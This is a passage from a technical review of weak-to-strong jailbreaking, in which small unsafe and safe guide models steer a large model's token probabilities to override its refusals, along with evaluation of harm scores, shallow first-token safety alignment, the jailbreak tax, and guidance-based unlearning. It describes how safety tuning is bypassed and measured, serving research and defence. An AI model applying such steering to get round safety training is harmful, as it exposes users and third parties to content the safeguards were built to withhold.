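The 70B target scored only slightly higher than the 13B target on all four sets, although it has more than five times as many parameters. One might expect a bigger difference if the large model's knowledge were the main source of the extra harm, but these scores aren't enough to determine where the content came from. The two measures sometimes ranked models differently. On MaliciousInstruct, the reward model rated the steered InternLM slightly less harmful than its guide (4.86 against 4.93), while GPT-4 rated it more harmful (4.83 against 4.31).

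Steering also compared well with changing the target's own weights to undo its safety tuning. For Llama 2 13B on AdvBench, the directly altered model had a 93.7% success rate and a harm score of 3.73, both slightly below the steered model's. For Vicuna, the altered model had a higher harm score, 4.38 against 4.31. The researchers made this comparison only for the three 13B targets. They had no altered version of the 70B model, for which the comparison matters most because retraining it is expensive.

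With a much smaller guide pair, at 1.3 billion parameters per model, the 70B target still answered 74.0% of the AdvBench requests. The pair together had 3.7% as many parameters as the target. The paper gives no harm score for these answers, so it is unclear whether they were any more useful than what a model that small could write alone.

Using an ordinary base model as the unsafe guide was much less successful, at 39.8% for the 13B target and 35.7% for the 70B. A base model also lacks a chat model's instruction training, so the difference between the unsafe and safe guides may have weakened the target's ability to answer questions as well as its refusals. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a released base model and its safety-tuned version can together produce more harmful output than the base model alone.

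The low success rates with a base guide are hard to reconcile with GPT-4's ratings. For the 70B target, the reported success rate on AdvBench was 35.7%, but GPT-4's average rating was 3.36. If the other 64.3% of answers were refusals rated 1, the lowest score, and every successful answer was rated 5, the average would be only 2.43. Either the average leaves out refusals, or the phrase test counted many answers as refusals that GPT-4 considered harmful, in which case 35.7% understates how often the attack worked. The paper also lists GPT-4 averages as low as 0.31 for some rival attacks, below the scale's minimum of 1.

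### What a successful attack means

Phrase matching can also miss refusals, which inflates the success rate. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B on 200 questions translated into Chinese and French. Without steering, the model had a success rate of 38.0% in French, compared with 1.3% on AdvBench in English. But its French answers had an average harm score of only 0.90, lower than the 1.12 for its English answers, nearly all of which were refusals. The questions were different, but the most likely explanation is that the test missed refusals written in French. With steering, the French success rate rose to 95.0% and the harm score to 4.35, so this error can't explain the attack's effect.

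The phrase test alone understates the difference in harm between steering and a rival attack that searches through ordinary sampling settings. By that test, the rival attack on Llama 2 70B succeeded on 99.0% of the MaliciousInstruct questions, almost the same as steering, but its harm score was 2.56, compared with 4.30 for steering. On AdvBench, it had a success rate of 80.3% and a harm score of 1.84.

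Later work has found the same problem across many attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks, not including weak-to-strong, on three models. Measured by phrase matching, 68.3% of the attacks succeeded on average, but only 26.8% did when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. The gap was biggest for translating requests into languages with little training data, which succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching and 2.7% by the judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to these translated requests, and 31 only translated the request back into English. For persuasion attacks on Vicuna, however, the judge gave the higher success rate, 100% compared with 92% by phrase matching.

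Human labels also show that an answer can contain no refusal and still fail as a jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of answers. One set contained 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them an explicit refusal. The annotators counted only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The better judges in the comparison break the decision into parts, such as whether the model refused and how specific its answer was.

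A non-refusal can be worthless because the model may not address the request or may address it badly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks which get past safety tuning also tend to reduce a model's capabilities, so counting non-refusals overstates the danger. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss with questions that have known answers. If a model gets 80% of the questions right before an attack and 60% of those it answers right afterwards, it has lost a quarter of its accuracy, a tax of 25%. AdvBench has no answer key, so nobody can calculate this tax for its requests.

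To check their measures, Zhao and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 100 answers from the steered 13B model for harm, from 0 for an explicit refusal to 5. Two people rated each answer, and the researchers kept the higher rating. They report that the workers agreed with the phrase test every time about whether the attack had succeeded. But the test had counted 99% of the answers to these questions as successes, so the sample contained almost no failures that the test could have misclassified.

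The check of automated harm scores against human ratings is more informative and less favourable. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.47, depending on the score and the type of correlation. Even at 0.47, one score accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other, though Zhao and colleagues call the correlations strong. Correlations tend to be lower when nearly every answer is harmful, because there is less variation to explain, so the scores may still separate harmful answers from refusals well. They are less reliable for comparing two harmful answers, which is necessary when comparing the guide with the steered target.

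The reward model learned which answers people prefer, and people can dislike an answer because it is bad as well as because it is dangerous, so its scores can't reliably separate the two. GPT-4's ratings can also be too high. To illustrate the top score of 5, the paper prints part of an answer about tax fraud that consists mostly of common knowledge and warnings about the tax authorities. The answer is somewhat more explicit than the guide's, which GPT-4 gave a 4, but it would not help anyone much.

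The evidence is much stronger for the change in refusals than for the change in harm. A rise from 0.2% to 99.2%, together with a large rise in both harm scores, is too big for the phrase list to explain. The half-point gap between the guide and the steered targets is small enough that a different judge could change it.

### Why the first tokens matter

Zhao and colleagues think steering works because safety tuning mainly affects the start of an answer. On their account, the safe and unsafe guides make very different predictions for the first few tokens. After that, their predictions are similar, so the guide difference is close to zero and the target's own predictions mostly determine the rest of the answer. This idea also led them to try a defence that trains the target further against harmful answers.

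They tested this by computing the KL divergence between the safe and unsafe models' predictions at each position *t* in an answer:

$$D_t = \sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(v)}$$

where both models have read the same question and the same answer so far. Suppose the safe model gives a refusal 99% and an answer 1%, and the unsafe model gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is about 2.9. If later in the answer one model splits its probability 60–40 between two tokens and the other splits it 65–35, the divergence is only about 0.005.

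The unsafe 7B model generated the answers, up to 256 tokens long. At each position, the safe 7B and 13B models computed their own probabilities for the next token, given the unsafe model's text so far. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence between safe and unsafe models was highest at the start and then declined. The models' ten most probable tokens overlapped by about 50% at the start and by more than 60% later.

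The safe 13B model differed more from the unsafe 7B model than the safe 7B model did. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model resists harmful requests better, but it could also be because models of different sizes make different predictions. The differences may have declined over time partly because a longer text often leaves fewer sensible ways to continue, so any two competent models will tend to agree.

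*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the opening has a special role. The paper compared the base and safety-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests, using answers that a third model had written. The divergence was again much higher in the first few tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on letting the unsafe model write the text.

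Qi and colleagues also changed the opening of the models' answers. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they began its answer with a short refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The model had no safety tuning, but it had learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by compliance. In the safety-tuned models, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of the beginning of a harmful answer.

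Qi and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example refusals put the refusal first and have no reason to write a response that starts by complying and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the model gets rewards for answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that if the text so far largely determines the next token, changes to the model's weights have little effect on that token's probability. Training in small steps then mostly changes the early tokens, which the preceding text determines less strongly.

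None of these measurements tracks the guide's influence while it is steering a target. The average divergence can also be low even when the guides differ sharply on a few later tokens, and one such token can change the rest of an answer. A more direct test is to steer only the opening of an answer and let the target continue without guidance. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) reports this test with harmless content, on a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to refuse mathematics.

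On grade-school word problems, the target gave a final answer 98% of the time when the guides steered only the opening, and every time when they steered throughout. Most of the answers were correct in both cases, so the target could evidently continue without the guides. But on the hardest competition problems, it gave a final answer 66% of the time with steering at the opening and 84% with steering throughout, so the guides still had some effect later, at least in long answers. Answers that ran past the length limit also counted as failures, which makes the comparison imperfect.

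Different training can change where in a response the models diverge. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and reports that divergence from the base model stays high well into the response to a harmful request but remains low on ordinary questions. *ShallowDefend* (2026), citing Qi and colleagues (2024), describes safety tuning in current models as concentrated in the first few tokens. Its own method has the model assess a request before deciding how to respond. The divergence then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Changing the first word of such a model's response would not be enough to make it continue with a harmful answer, but steering its decision might be.

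### Newer targets

All five targets in the main experiments date from 2023. Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, and report more than 95% success and a harm score of 3.74 on MaliciousInstruct. This extends the result to a newer model, but only within the Llama family, and the paper gives no score for the guide alone. The Llama 2 targets scored about 4.3 on the same questions, so the newer target's answers were, if anything, rated less harmful.

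Lu and colleagues ran the main independent test on later models. They tried the original method and several alternatives on Llama 3.3 70B and on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used 200 requests from each of two benchmarks and had a trained classifier judge whether the answers were harmful, which is stricter than checking for refusal phrases.

On gpt-oss-120b, the original weak-to-strong method's success rate stayed below 30%, far lower than the 99% on Llama 2, although the requests and the definition of success also changed. Lu and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to stronger safety training, which includes teaching it to reason about safety rules. If that reasoning determines whether the model complies, the first token matters less than in Llama 2, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

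The resistance failed against a revised version of the attack that combined the target and guides differently. This version succeeded as often as the small unsafe guide did alone, so, as with Llama 2, any added danger would have to come from better answers rather than more frequent ones. Lu and colleagues were promoting the revision, which gave them an interest in the original method doing badly, so an independent comparison of the two would be valuable.

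Nobody appears to have published an independent test of weak-to-strong jailbreaking on a model released in 2026. Zhao and colleagues left closed models for future work and described an attack on them as theoretically feasible but unverified. Steering requires the target model's token probabilities, so the measured risk applies mainly to models whose weights anyone can download.

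## Which model supplied the knowledge

The guides can make a target answer requests it would have refused, change the style of its answers (such as layout, level of detail or a confident tone), or supply factual content it never learned. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, a steered target may comply but get everything wrong, or it may present its own facts in the guide's layout.

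Zhao and colleagues make two easily confused claims about which model supplies the harmful knowledge. They introduce their attack by saying that its arithmetic "transfers harmful knowledge from the small model to the large one". After testing several model families, they conclude that the attack can "better exploit the knowledge from strong models". Removing dangerous facts from the large model does little good if the small model supplies them. If the large model supplies them, the pair of small models only gets it to output them, and the attack becomes more dangerous as target models learn more. Both claims could be true of different facts, but each needs its own evidence.

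### Splitting the odds of a right answer

Suppose that at some step the target has to choose between a correct token *c* and a wrong token *w*. In the steering rule, the rescaling is the same for both tokens, so it disappears when one divides the first steered probability by the second. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\tilde p(c)}{\tilde p(w)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{target}}(c)}{p_{\text{target}}(w)} + \alpha\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(c)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(w)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(c)}{p_{\text{safe}}(w)}\right]$$

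The left-hand side is the steered model's log-odds of answering correctly. The first term on the right is the target's own log-odds, and the bracket is the guides' contribution. If the training that made one guide unsafe raised the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by the same factor, the bracket is zero and the steered model has the same log-odds as the target. The bracket is also zero for a fact that both guides have learned equally well, because their log-odds cancel.

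The same equation can measure the other kinds of transfer. Replacing *c* and *w* with the first token of an answer and the first token of a refusal gives the change in willingness, and using two wordings of the same fact gives the change in style.

As a harmless example, suppose that researchers invent a novelist and decide that her birthplace is Lisbon. When a user asks where she was born, the target can refuse, answer "Lisbon" or answer "Porto". With α at 1, two quite different situations lead to the same result:

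| | Refuse | Lisbon (correct) | Porto (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: target alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Case A: guides multiply by | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Case A: steered target | 0.083 | 0.734 | 0.183 |
| Case B: target alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Case B: guides multiply by | 0.1 | 16 | 4 |
| Case B: steered target | 0.083 | 0.734 | 0.183 |

In both cases the multiplication gives 0.09, 0.80 and 0.20, and dividing each by their total, 1.09, gives the steered probabilities. The steered target is four times as likely to answer Lisbon as the other city. In case A, the target's own probabilities already had this four-to-one ratio, apart from its refusals, perhaps because its training data included the novelist's biography, and the guides raised both cities equally. In case B, the target gave the two cities equal probability, and the guides supplied the whole preference. Someone who saw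 only the steered answers could not tell the two cases apart, even with thousands of answers.

The knowledge can also come from both the target and the guides. If each source favours Lisbon by two to one, the steered odds are again four to one.

The split is exact only for a single token. For a longer answer, one can add up the log-odds from each step, but once two answers diverge, the rescaling differs between them and no longer cancels. For whole paragraphs, the equation is therefore more useful for choosing experiments than for calculating how much each model contributed.

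### Telling the two cases apart

An obvious control is to question each guide on its own. Suppose the safe guide refuses 91% of the time and splits its remaining probability evenly between the two cities. The unsafe guide must then refuse 9% of the time to produce the multipliers in the table. When it answers, it names Lisbon 50% of the time in case A, which is no better than chance, and 80% of the time in case B.

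Both guides need testing, because the unsafe guide's score alone can overstate or understate what the guides contribute. If both guides favour Lisbon over Porto by four to one, the unsafe guide scores well alone, but the difference between the guides contributes nothing to the choice of city. If the unsafe guide rates the two cities equally likely and the safe guide favours Porto by four to one, the difference favours Lisbon by four to one, though neither guide would reliably name Lisbon.

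A small gain by the steered target over the unsafe, tuned guide does not prove that the target lacks the relevant knowledge. As Liu and colleagues point out for proxy-tuning, when α is 1 the terms can be regrouped so that the steered log-odds equal the tuned guide's log-odds plus the difference between the target's and the untuned guide's. Any improvement over the tuned guide therefore depends on how much higher the target's log-odds for right answers are than the untuned guide's. If the two are equally high for some fact, that fact adds nothing to the improvement.

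Liu and colleagues' trivia results illustrate both points. Their 7-billion-parameter guide, trained on trivia questions, got 55.8% right on its own. The 13-billion-parameter target got 36.8% without steering and 55.9% with it. Because the guide alone did just as well, the target's improvement doesn't show that steering drew out its hidden knowledge. The 13B model did have the knowledge, though, since training it directly on the questions raised its score to 59.5%. With a 70B target and the same guides, the steered score was 62.7%. The extra 6.9 points over the guide must come from the larger target, since nothing else had changed.

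A cleaner control uses facts that the guides cannot have learned. Researchers could put the invented novelist's biography in the target's training data and keep it out of the guides'. If the steered target then names Lisbon more often than guessing would explain, the fact came from the target. Because a model could guess Lisbon from a Portuguese-sounding name, the researchers would also need to measure how often guesses are correct, using a second set of invented novelists whose biographies are in no model's training data.

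The reverse control uses a target known to lack the fact, ideally a model with the same training minus the biography, which exact unlearning produces. If the steered answers stay correct, the guides supplied the fact. Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 comes close. OpenAI reported that the model's training data stopped in September 2021, and the news questions dated from June 2022 onwards. But even without steering, GPT-3.5 scored about twice as high as chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that some answers were guessable or that later tuning had added newer information. The target could therefore already answer some of the questions, and only the small further gain from steering clearly came from the guides.

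All of these controls require scoring accuracy instead of compliance. Suppose the guides in case B multiplied Porto by 16 and Lisbon by 4. The steered target would still refuse only 8.3% of the time, but it would name the wrong city in 80% of its answers. A test that counts refusals would give the same attack success rate as before.

Two further checks follow from the equation. The first is to vary the steering strength, α. In case A, the odds of Lisbon over Porto stay at four to one whatever α is, because the guides assign the two cities equal probability. In case B, the odds are two to one when α is 0.5 and sixteen to one when α is 2. The second check is to take questions with known answers and look up the probability each model assigns to the right one, since steering already requires the token probabilities of all three models.

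### What the jailbreaking study can show

Zhao and colleagues ran one of these controls by testing the unsafe guide alone. Its harm scores were lower than those of the guided larger models, which suggests that the larger models contributed something but doesn't show what. The researchers also suspect that amplifying the difference between the guides makes answers more harmful, in which case part of the gain came from the guides.

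The study did not include the other controls. It did not check whether answers were correct, test facts that the guides were known to lack, or use a target known to lack the relevant knowledge. It came closest to varying the target's knowledge when it compared the 13B and 70B models, whose harm scores were almost equal. But the 13B model did not lack the relevant knowledge, and harm scores don't measure knowledge.

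Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack does more than copy the small unsafe guide. To support this, they compared the steered targets' answers with the guide's, using several measures of overlap. BLEU counts how many runs of one to four consecutive words in one text also occur in the other, and ROUGE-1 counts shared single words. For sentence similarity, a separate small model turns each answer into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and the score measures how closely two lists align.

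| Steered target and test set | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, AdvBench | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 13B, MaliciousInstruct | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 70B, AdvBench | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 70B, MaliciousInstruct | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Zhao and colleagues note that a BLEU score above 0.3 generally counts as good for a translation, and conclude from the lower scores that the steered models produce distinct outputs. The wording is certainly different, but that is weak evidence that the facts are. For example, "She was born in Lisbon" and "The novelist's birthplace is Lisbon" state the same fact, but their BLEU score is zero because they share only one word. The score is 0.67 for "She was born in Lisbon" and "She was born in Porto", which contradict each other.

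The sentence similarity scores can't show which model supplied the knowledge. Scores of 0.79 to 0.87 suggest that the guide and the steered targets wrote about much the same things, as expected of answers to the same question. The two contradictory sentences would probably score high as well. The scores also need a baseline, such as the similarity between two of the unsafe guide's answers to the same request. Sampling alone can change the wording a good deal, so a BLEU score of 0.2 might be normal for two answers from the same model.

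The claim about exploiting the large model's knowledge seems more likely than the other to hold for most facts. The two guides share the same pretraining, so most of their knowledge should cancel in the difference between them. In the experiments on emulated fine-tuning, factual accuracy also mostly followed the size of the target. But if the training that separates the unsafe guide from the safe one taught it new facts as well as willingness to comply, the guide difference would carry those facts to the target, just as a guide difference carried recent news to GPT-3.5.

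### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

Researchers have studied the quality of jailbroken answers more thoroughly for attacks that change the prompt than for guided decoding. An early attempt to measure it was *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, from 2024. It introduced 313 forbidden questions, chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, and had a language model grade each response by the formula

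$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

To check the grader, five people rated each of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from matching refusal phrases averaged 0.48 higher than the human scores, and the new grader's scores averaged 0.01 higher. The new grader's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by effectiveness had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. For phrase matching the correlation was −0.39, so it tended to rank attacks higher when people rated them less effective.

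The study's finding that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable comes from two experiments that separate willingness from ability. The researchers applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its safety tuning. Dolphin was already willing to answer, so any drop in its scores had to come from reduced ability. They also tested GPT-4o by applying the attacks to harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower scores the most.

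The formula has no term for correctness. A detailed, confident account of the novelist's childhood in Porto would score well unless the grader knew it was wrong. This matters more for specialised questions, where a grader may be unable to tell a plausible error from the truth, than for questions whose answers are easy to look up.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) solved this problem by using questions with known answers, mainly 1,000 on biosecurity from WMDP and 1,000 grade-school maths word problems. These are harmless, so the researchers first had to make models refuse them. They did this by instructing the models to refuse, by training them further, or by changing the everyday objects in the word problems to things like bombs, which triggered the models' existing safety tuning. They then applied eight attacks and calculated the tax for each as a share of the model's accuracy before the refusal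 training. The tax leaves out refusals, so for a weak attack it is based on only the few questions the model answered, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the word problems. The most damaging attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, eliminated 91% of that accuracy, leaving it at about 8%. Retraining the model to undo its refusals, or simply telling it to answer, largely preserved its accuracy, so the ability had survived the refusal training and the rewriting attack caused the loss. Attacks with similar success rates often reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers to over 99% of the reworded sums, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

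The size of a tax is hard to interpret without knowing the score from guessing. The 70B model originally got 79.2% of the biosecurity questions right, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so a tax of about 68% would bring its score down to the level of guessing. On word problems, where guessing almost never works, the tax can approach 100%.

None of the eight attacks was guided decoding. The most similar was retraining, which steering imitates. Retraining's low tax suggests that steering may also preserve most of a target's knowledge. Lu and colleagues found support for this when they steered a target trained to refuse mathematics, and most of its answers to grade-school problems were correct. But small guides can often solve such problems too, so correct answers alone don't show which model solved them.

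### Smaller losses in stronger models

The tax may also depend on how capable the target is. *The Jailbreak Tax* found that it did not shrink with size across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that it clearly declined as Anthropic's Claude models became more capable. They applied 28 attacks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each attack. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

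The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Of the 28 attacks, 19 encode the request, so the model has to decode it before answering. In a sample of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks that added more text to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Steering avoids these losses because it leaves the request in plain language and adds nothing to it, but it can introduce others because the guides may push the target towards their own mistakes.

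Jailbreaks impaired factual recall less than reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions, where thinking before answering hardly helps, and 21.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where it helps a lot. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because they had only five sets of questions, which also differ in other ways. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release. That seems right for factual questions in particular, where the strongest model lost very little.

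More recent proposals require an answer to be correct before it counts as a success. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts responses into five categories: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) requires a successful answer to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order where order matters, and complete enough to use. The second paper still treats a wrong answer to a harmful request as a failure of the model's safety policy. By that standard, a steered target that answers "Porto" has failed to refuse, even though it gave the user no correct information.

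In a prompt-based attack, a correct answer must come from the one model involved or from the prompt, but guided decoding has three possible sources, so the jailbreak tax must be read slightly differently. In the Lisbon example, assume that safety tuning taught the target to refuse but did not change the proportions in which it chooses between the cities. In case A, the target was right 80% of the time before safety tuning and is right in 80% of its steered answers, so the tax is zero. In case B, its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, a tax of −60%. A negative tax would be a strong sign that the guides had supplied content, provided that the original model had been willing to answer and had understood the task. A tax near zero is more ambiguous, because facts gained from the guides could offset accuracy lost through steering.

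Harm scores can't make these distinctions, because they combine willingness, style and content in one number. On AdvBench, GPT-4 gave the Llama 2 guide an average of 3.47 out of 5 and the steered targets 3.84 and 4.07. StrongREJECT tested a similar GPT-4 harm rating and found that it differed from the human score by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even among responses that people had judged at least partly harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is about 0.85 points, more than the gap between the guide and either target. Random errors would mostly average out over many answers, but a consistent preference for a larger model's more polished writing would not. The steered targets' higher scores could therefore reflect more knowledge than the guide had, or only better writing.

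## Guidance that hides unlearned text and guidance that brings it back

Unlearning experiments can show more clearly than jailbreaking experiments which model supplied an answer, because the researchers choose the facts, know which models have trained on them, and can compare each answer with the original text.

### Training a small model to hide what a large one knows

In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to unlearn text without access to the target's weights. They start with two identical small models, so the guide difference between them is zero for every token and the target behaves as usual. They then train one small model and leave the other and the target unchanged. The training objective applies to the steered target's predictions, not to the small model's own. With gradient ascent, for example, the small model changes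 until the three models together give the forget-set answers a low probability. On other questions the two small models should still agree, so the target's predictions should not change.

Proxy-tuning trains the guide on its task separately from the target and then transfers the change through steering, while offset unlearning trains the guide to correct one particular target.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, with 10 of the 200 invented authors as the forget set. They scored answers by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order. Before unlearning, the target model scored 95.6%, while a model retrained without the ten authors scored 38.9%. The retrained model can score well above zero partly because the correct answers repeat words from the questions. Steering lowered the target model's score to between 36.3% and 39.6%,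 depending on the unlearning method. The researchers had adjusted the learning rate to match the retrained model's score, which let them compare side effects at the same level of apparent forgetting.

Steering with gradient ascent lowered the target's score on the 190 authors it was supposed to remember from 96.3% to 41.0%. Training the target directly with the same method left it at 51.2%. Steering did less damage on questions about real authors, where the target scored 75.0%, compared with 52.3% after direct training.

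The target's weights had not changed, so they still encoded the same facts about the 190 retained authors. Yet its score on those authors fell by 55 points, to a level close to the retrained model's score on authors absent from its training data. A test score can therefore drop this much without any loss of stored knowledge.

Data relabelling, another of the methods, trains a model to answer forget-set questions with a phrase such as "I don't have that information". The steered target's word overlap fell to 36.3%, but it still gave the correct answers a probability of 91.5%, compared with 98.3% before unlearning and 15.2% for the retrained model. The two results are compatible because TOFU takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If a model gives the first token of a 20-token answer a probability of 20% and each of the others 99%, the average is 91%, though the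 model would begin this answer only one time in five.

Relabelling may therefore have changed little beyond how answers begin, as also seems to be true of safety tuning. Direct training on the same relabelled answers gave 92.5%, so this is not specific to steering.

Huang and colleagues list privacy as an advantage of offset unlearning. Some rival methods put examples from the forget set in the prompt, so the developer has to keep a growing list of sensitive data. Offset unlearning doesn't need that list after training. But the target model still encodes the data, and anyone who runs it without the guides gets the original answers.

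### Subtracting a model that remembers

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces unlearning from logit difference, which reverses the usual training goal. The method trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the target model's.

Ji and colleagues wanted to avoid two problems with gradient ascent. It has no natural stopping point, because a model can always give the unwanted text an even lower probability, and the developer can protect only the knowledge covered by a small sample of other documents. They used gradient ascent to make a model forget Isaac Newton, who was born on Christmas Day. After five passes through the data, the model also said it didn't know when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was born, a fact the protective sample hadn't covered. After ten, it answered questions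 about Newton, Aristotle and Hinton by repeating the word "Christmas".

The assistant has an easier task, which is to memorise the forget set and give every token the same probability on everything else. Subtracting the same amount from every logit has no effect once the logits are rescaled into probabilities, so the target's answers about Aristotle should stay the same. On questions about Newton, the assistant strongly predicts the right words, and subtracting its logits makes the target less likely to produce them. The method fits the usual steering rule if we treat the second guide as a model that always gives every token the same probability.

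Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the target's own first few layers. For Llama 2 7B, eight layers contain 1.1 billion parameters, and training adjusted fewer than 20 million added parameters. They report no loss of general usefulness on TOFU, whereas the strongest rival method lost 17% on average at a comparable level of forgetting.

The steered answers can still differ from those of a model that never saw the data. In the Newton example, after ten passes the steered model answered that Newton was a fictional character. A model with no information about Newton would have no particular reason to deny that he existed. This is a single example, not a measured error rate, but it shows that strong suppression can leave a trace of what the developer tried to hide.

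The assistant model is also a risk. It is a small model trained to memorize the forget set and little else, so a developer who uses it to comply with a deletion request creates a second, more concentrated copy of the data.

### Output that matches a retrained model

In *UCD* (unlearning via contrastive decoding), Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) train two copies of the same small base model as guides, one on the forget set and the other on the data the target should keep. They then subtract the difference between the guides' log-probabilities from the target's.

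Suppose the target has learned the invented novelist's biography and gives Lisbon 90% and Porto 10%. The guide trained on the forget set gives the same probabilities, and the clean guide, which never saw the biography, gives each city 50%. With α at 1, steering multiplies Lisbon's probability by 0.5/0.9 and Porto's by 0.5/0.1, so both end up at 50%. Without the guides, the target gives Lisbon 90% again. With α at 2, Lisbon falls to 10%, and anyone who noticed that the target rarely answers Lisbon could work out that it is the correct answer.

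Suriyakumar and colleagues also show when the method would reproduce a retrained model exactly. Suppose that for every token

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{forget guide}}(v)}{p_{\text{clean guide}}(v)} = m\,\log\frac{p_{\text{target}}(v)}{p_{\text{retrained}}(v)}$$

where *m* is the same for all tokens. Setting α to 1/*m* then subtracts exactly the log-ratio on the right from the target's log-probability, which leaves the log-probability of the retrained model. The condition is a little looser than the one for proxy-tuning, because the small models may change more or less than the large one would, as long as they change in proportion. It is unlikely to hold exactly in practice, and the researchers offer the argument as intuition for why the method works.

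In the main experiments, 7-billion-parameter guides steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. These are some of the results on the news articles from MUSE, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Recites forgotten articles | Answers questions about forgotten articles | Answers questions about retained articles | Membership leakage (ideal is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the articles | 20.99 | 38.08 | 46.15 | 0.00 |
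| Steered with UCD | 20.5 | 36.38 | 43.87 | 9.55 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.97 |
| Negative preference optimization, with training on retained data | 1.02 | 28.78 | 34.27 | 64.58 |

The steered model scored within about two points of the retrained model on both tests of forgetting, and close to it on retained articles. Gradient ascent scored zero on both forgotten and retained articles, so it achieved perfect forgetting only by ruining the model. Negative preference optimization cut recitation far below the retrained model's level, which helps explain why a test that detects training data could still pick out the forgotten articles.

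Suriyakumar and colleagues tried four values of α and reported the best, so a developer who had to choose α without a retrained model to compare against might get worse results. The leakage score is also somewhat further from zero than its reported margin of 6.65.

On TOFU, the statistical test that Maini and colleagues introduced did not distinguish the steered 13B model from a retrained one when the forget set was 5% of the authors. With 13B guides and a 70B target, forgetting was again close to the retrained model's, but general usefulness was about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. The higher usefulness is welcome, but it shows that steering did not reproduce the retrained model. The researchers attribute the improvement to contrastive decoding, which earlier work had found to improve text in general.

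Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that UCD computes no new model, and they warn that calling it permanent deletion would be misleading. The target's weights still encode everything it learned from the articles, yet its steered output scores almost the same as that of a model never trained on them. Matching a retrained model on recitation and question-answering therefore can't show that a model's knowledge has been removed. Someone who can use the model only through the developer's service may get little more from it than from a retrained model, but anyone with the weights can run it without the guides.

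The method also needs a small model that has never seen the forget set. The news articles were published after Llama 2's training data ended, so the original small model was clean. Suriyakumar and colleagues could not run the Harry Potter half of MUSE, because getting a clean version of Llama 2 would have required pretraining one from scratch. They instead tried a small model that had gone through approximate unlearning. This improved forgetting over the approximate method alone when that method was already fairly good, but gave no meaningful improvement when it was poor.

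### Recovering text after exact unlearning

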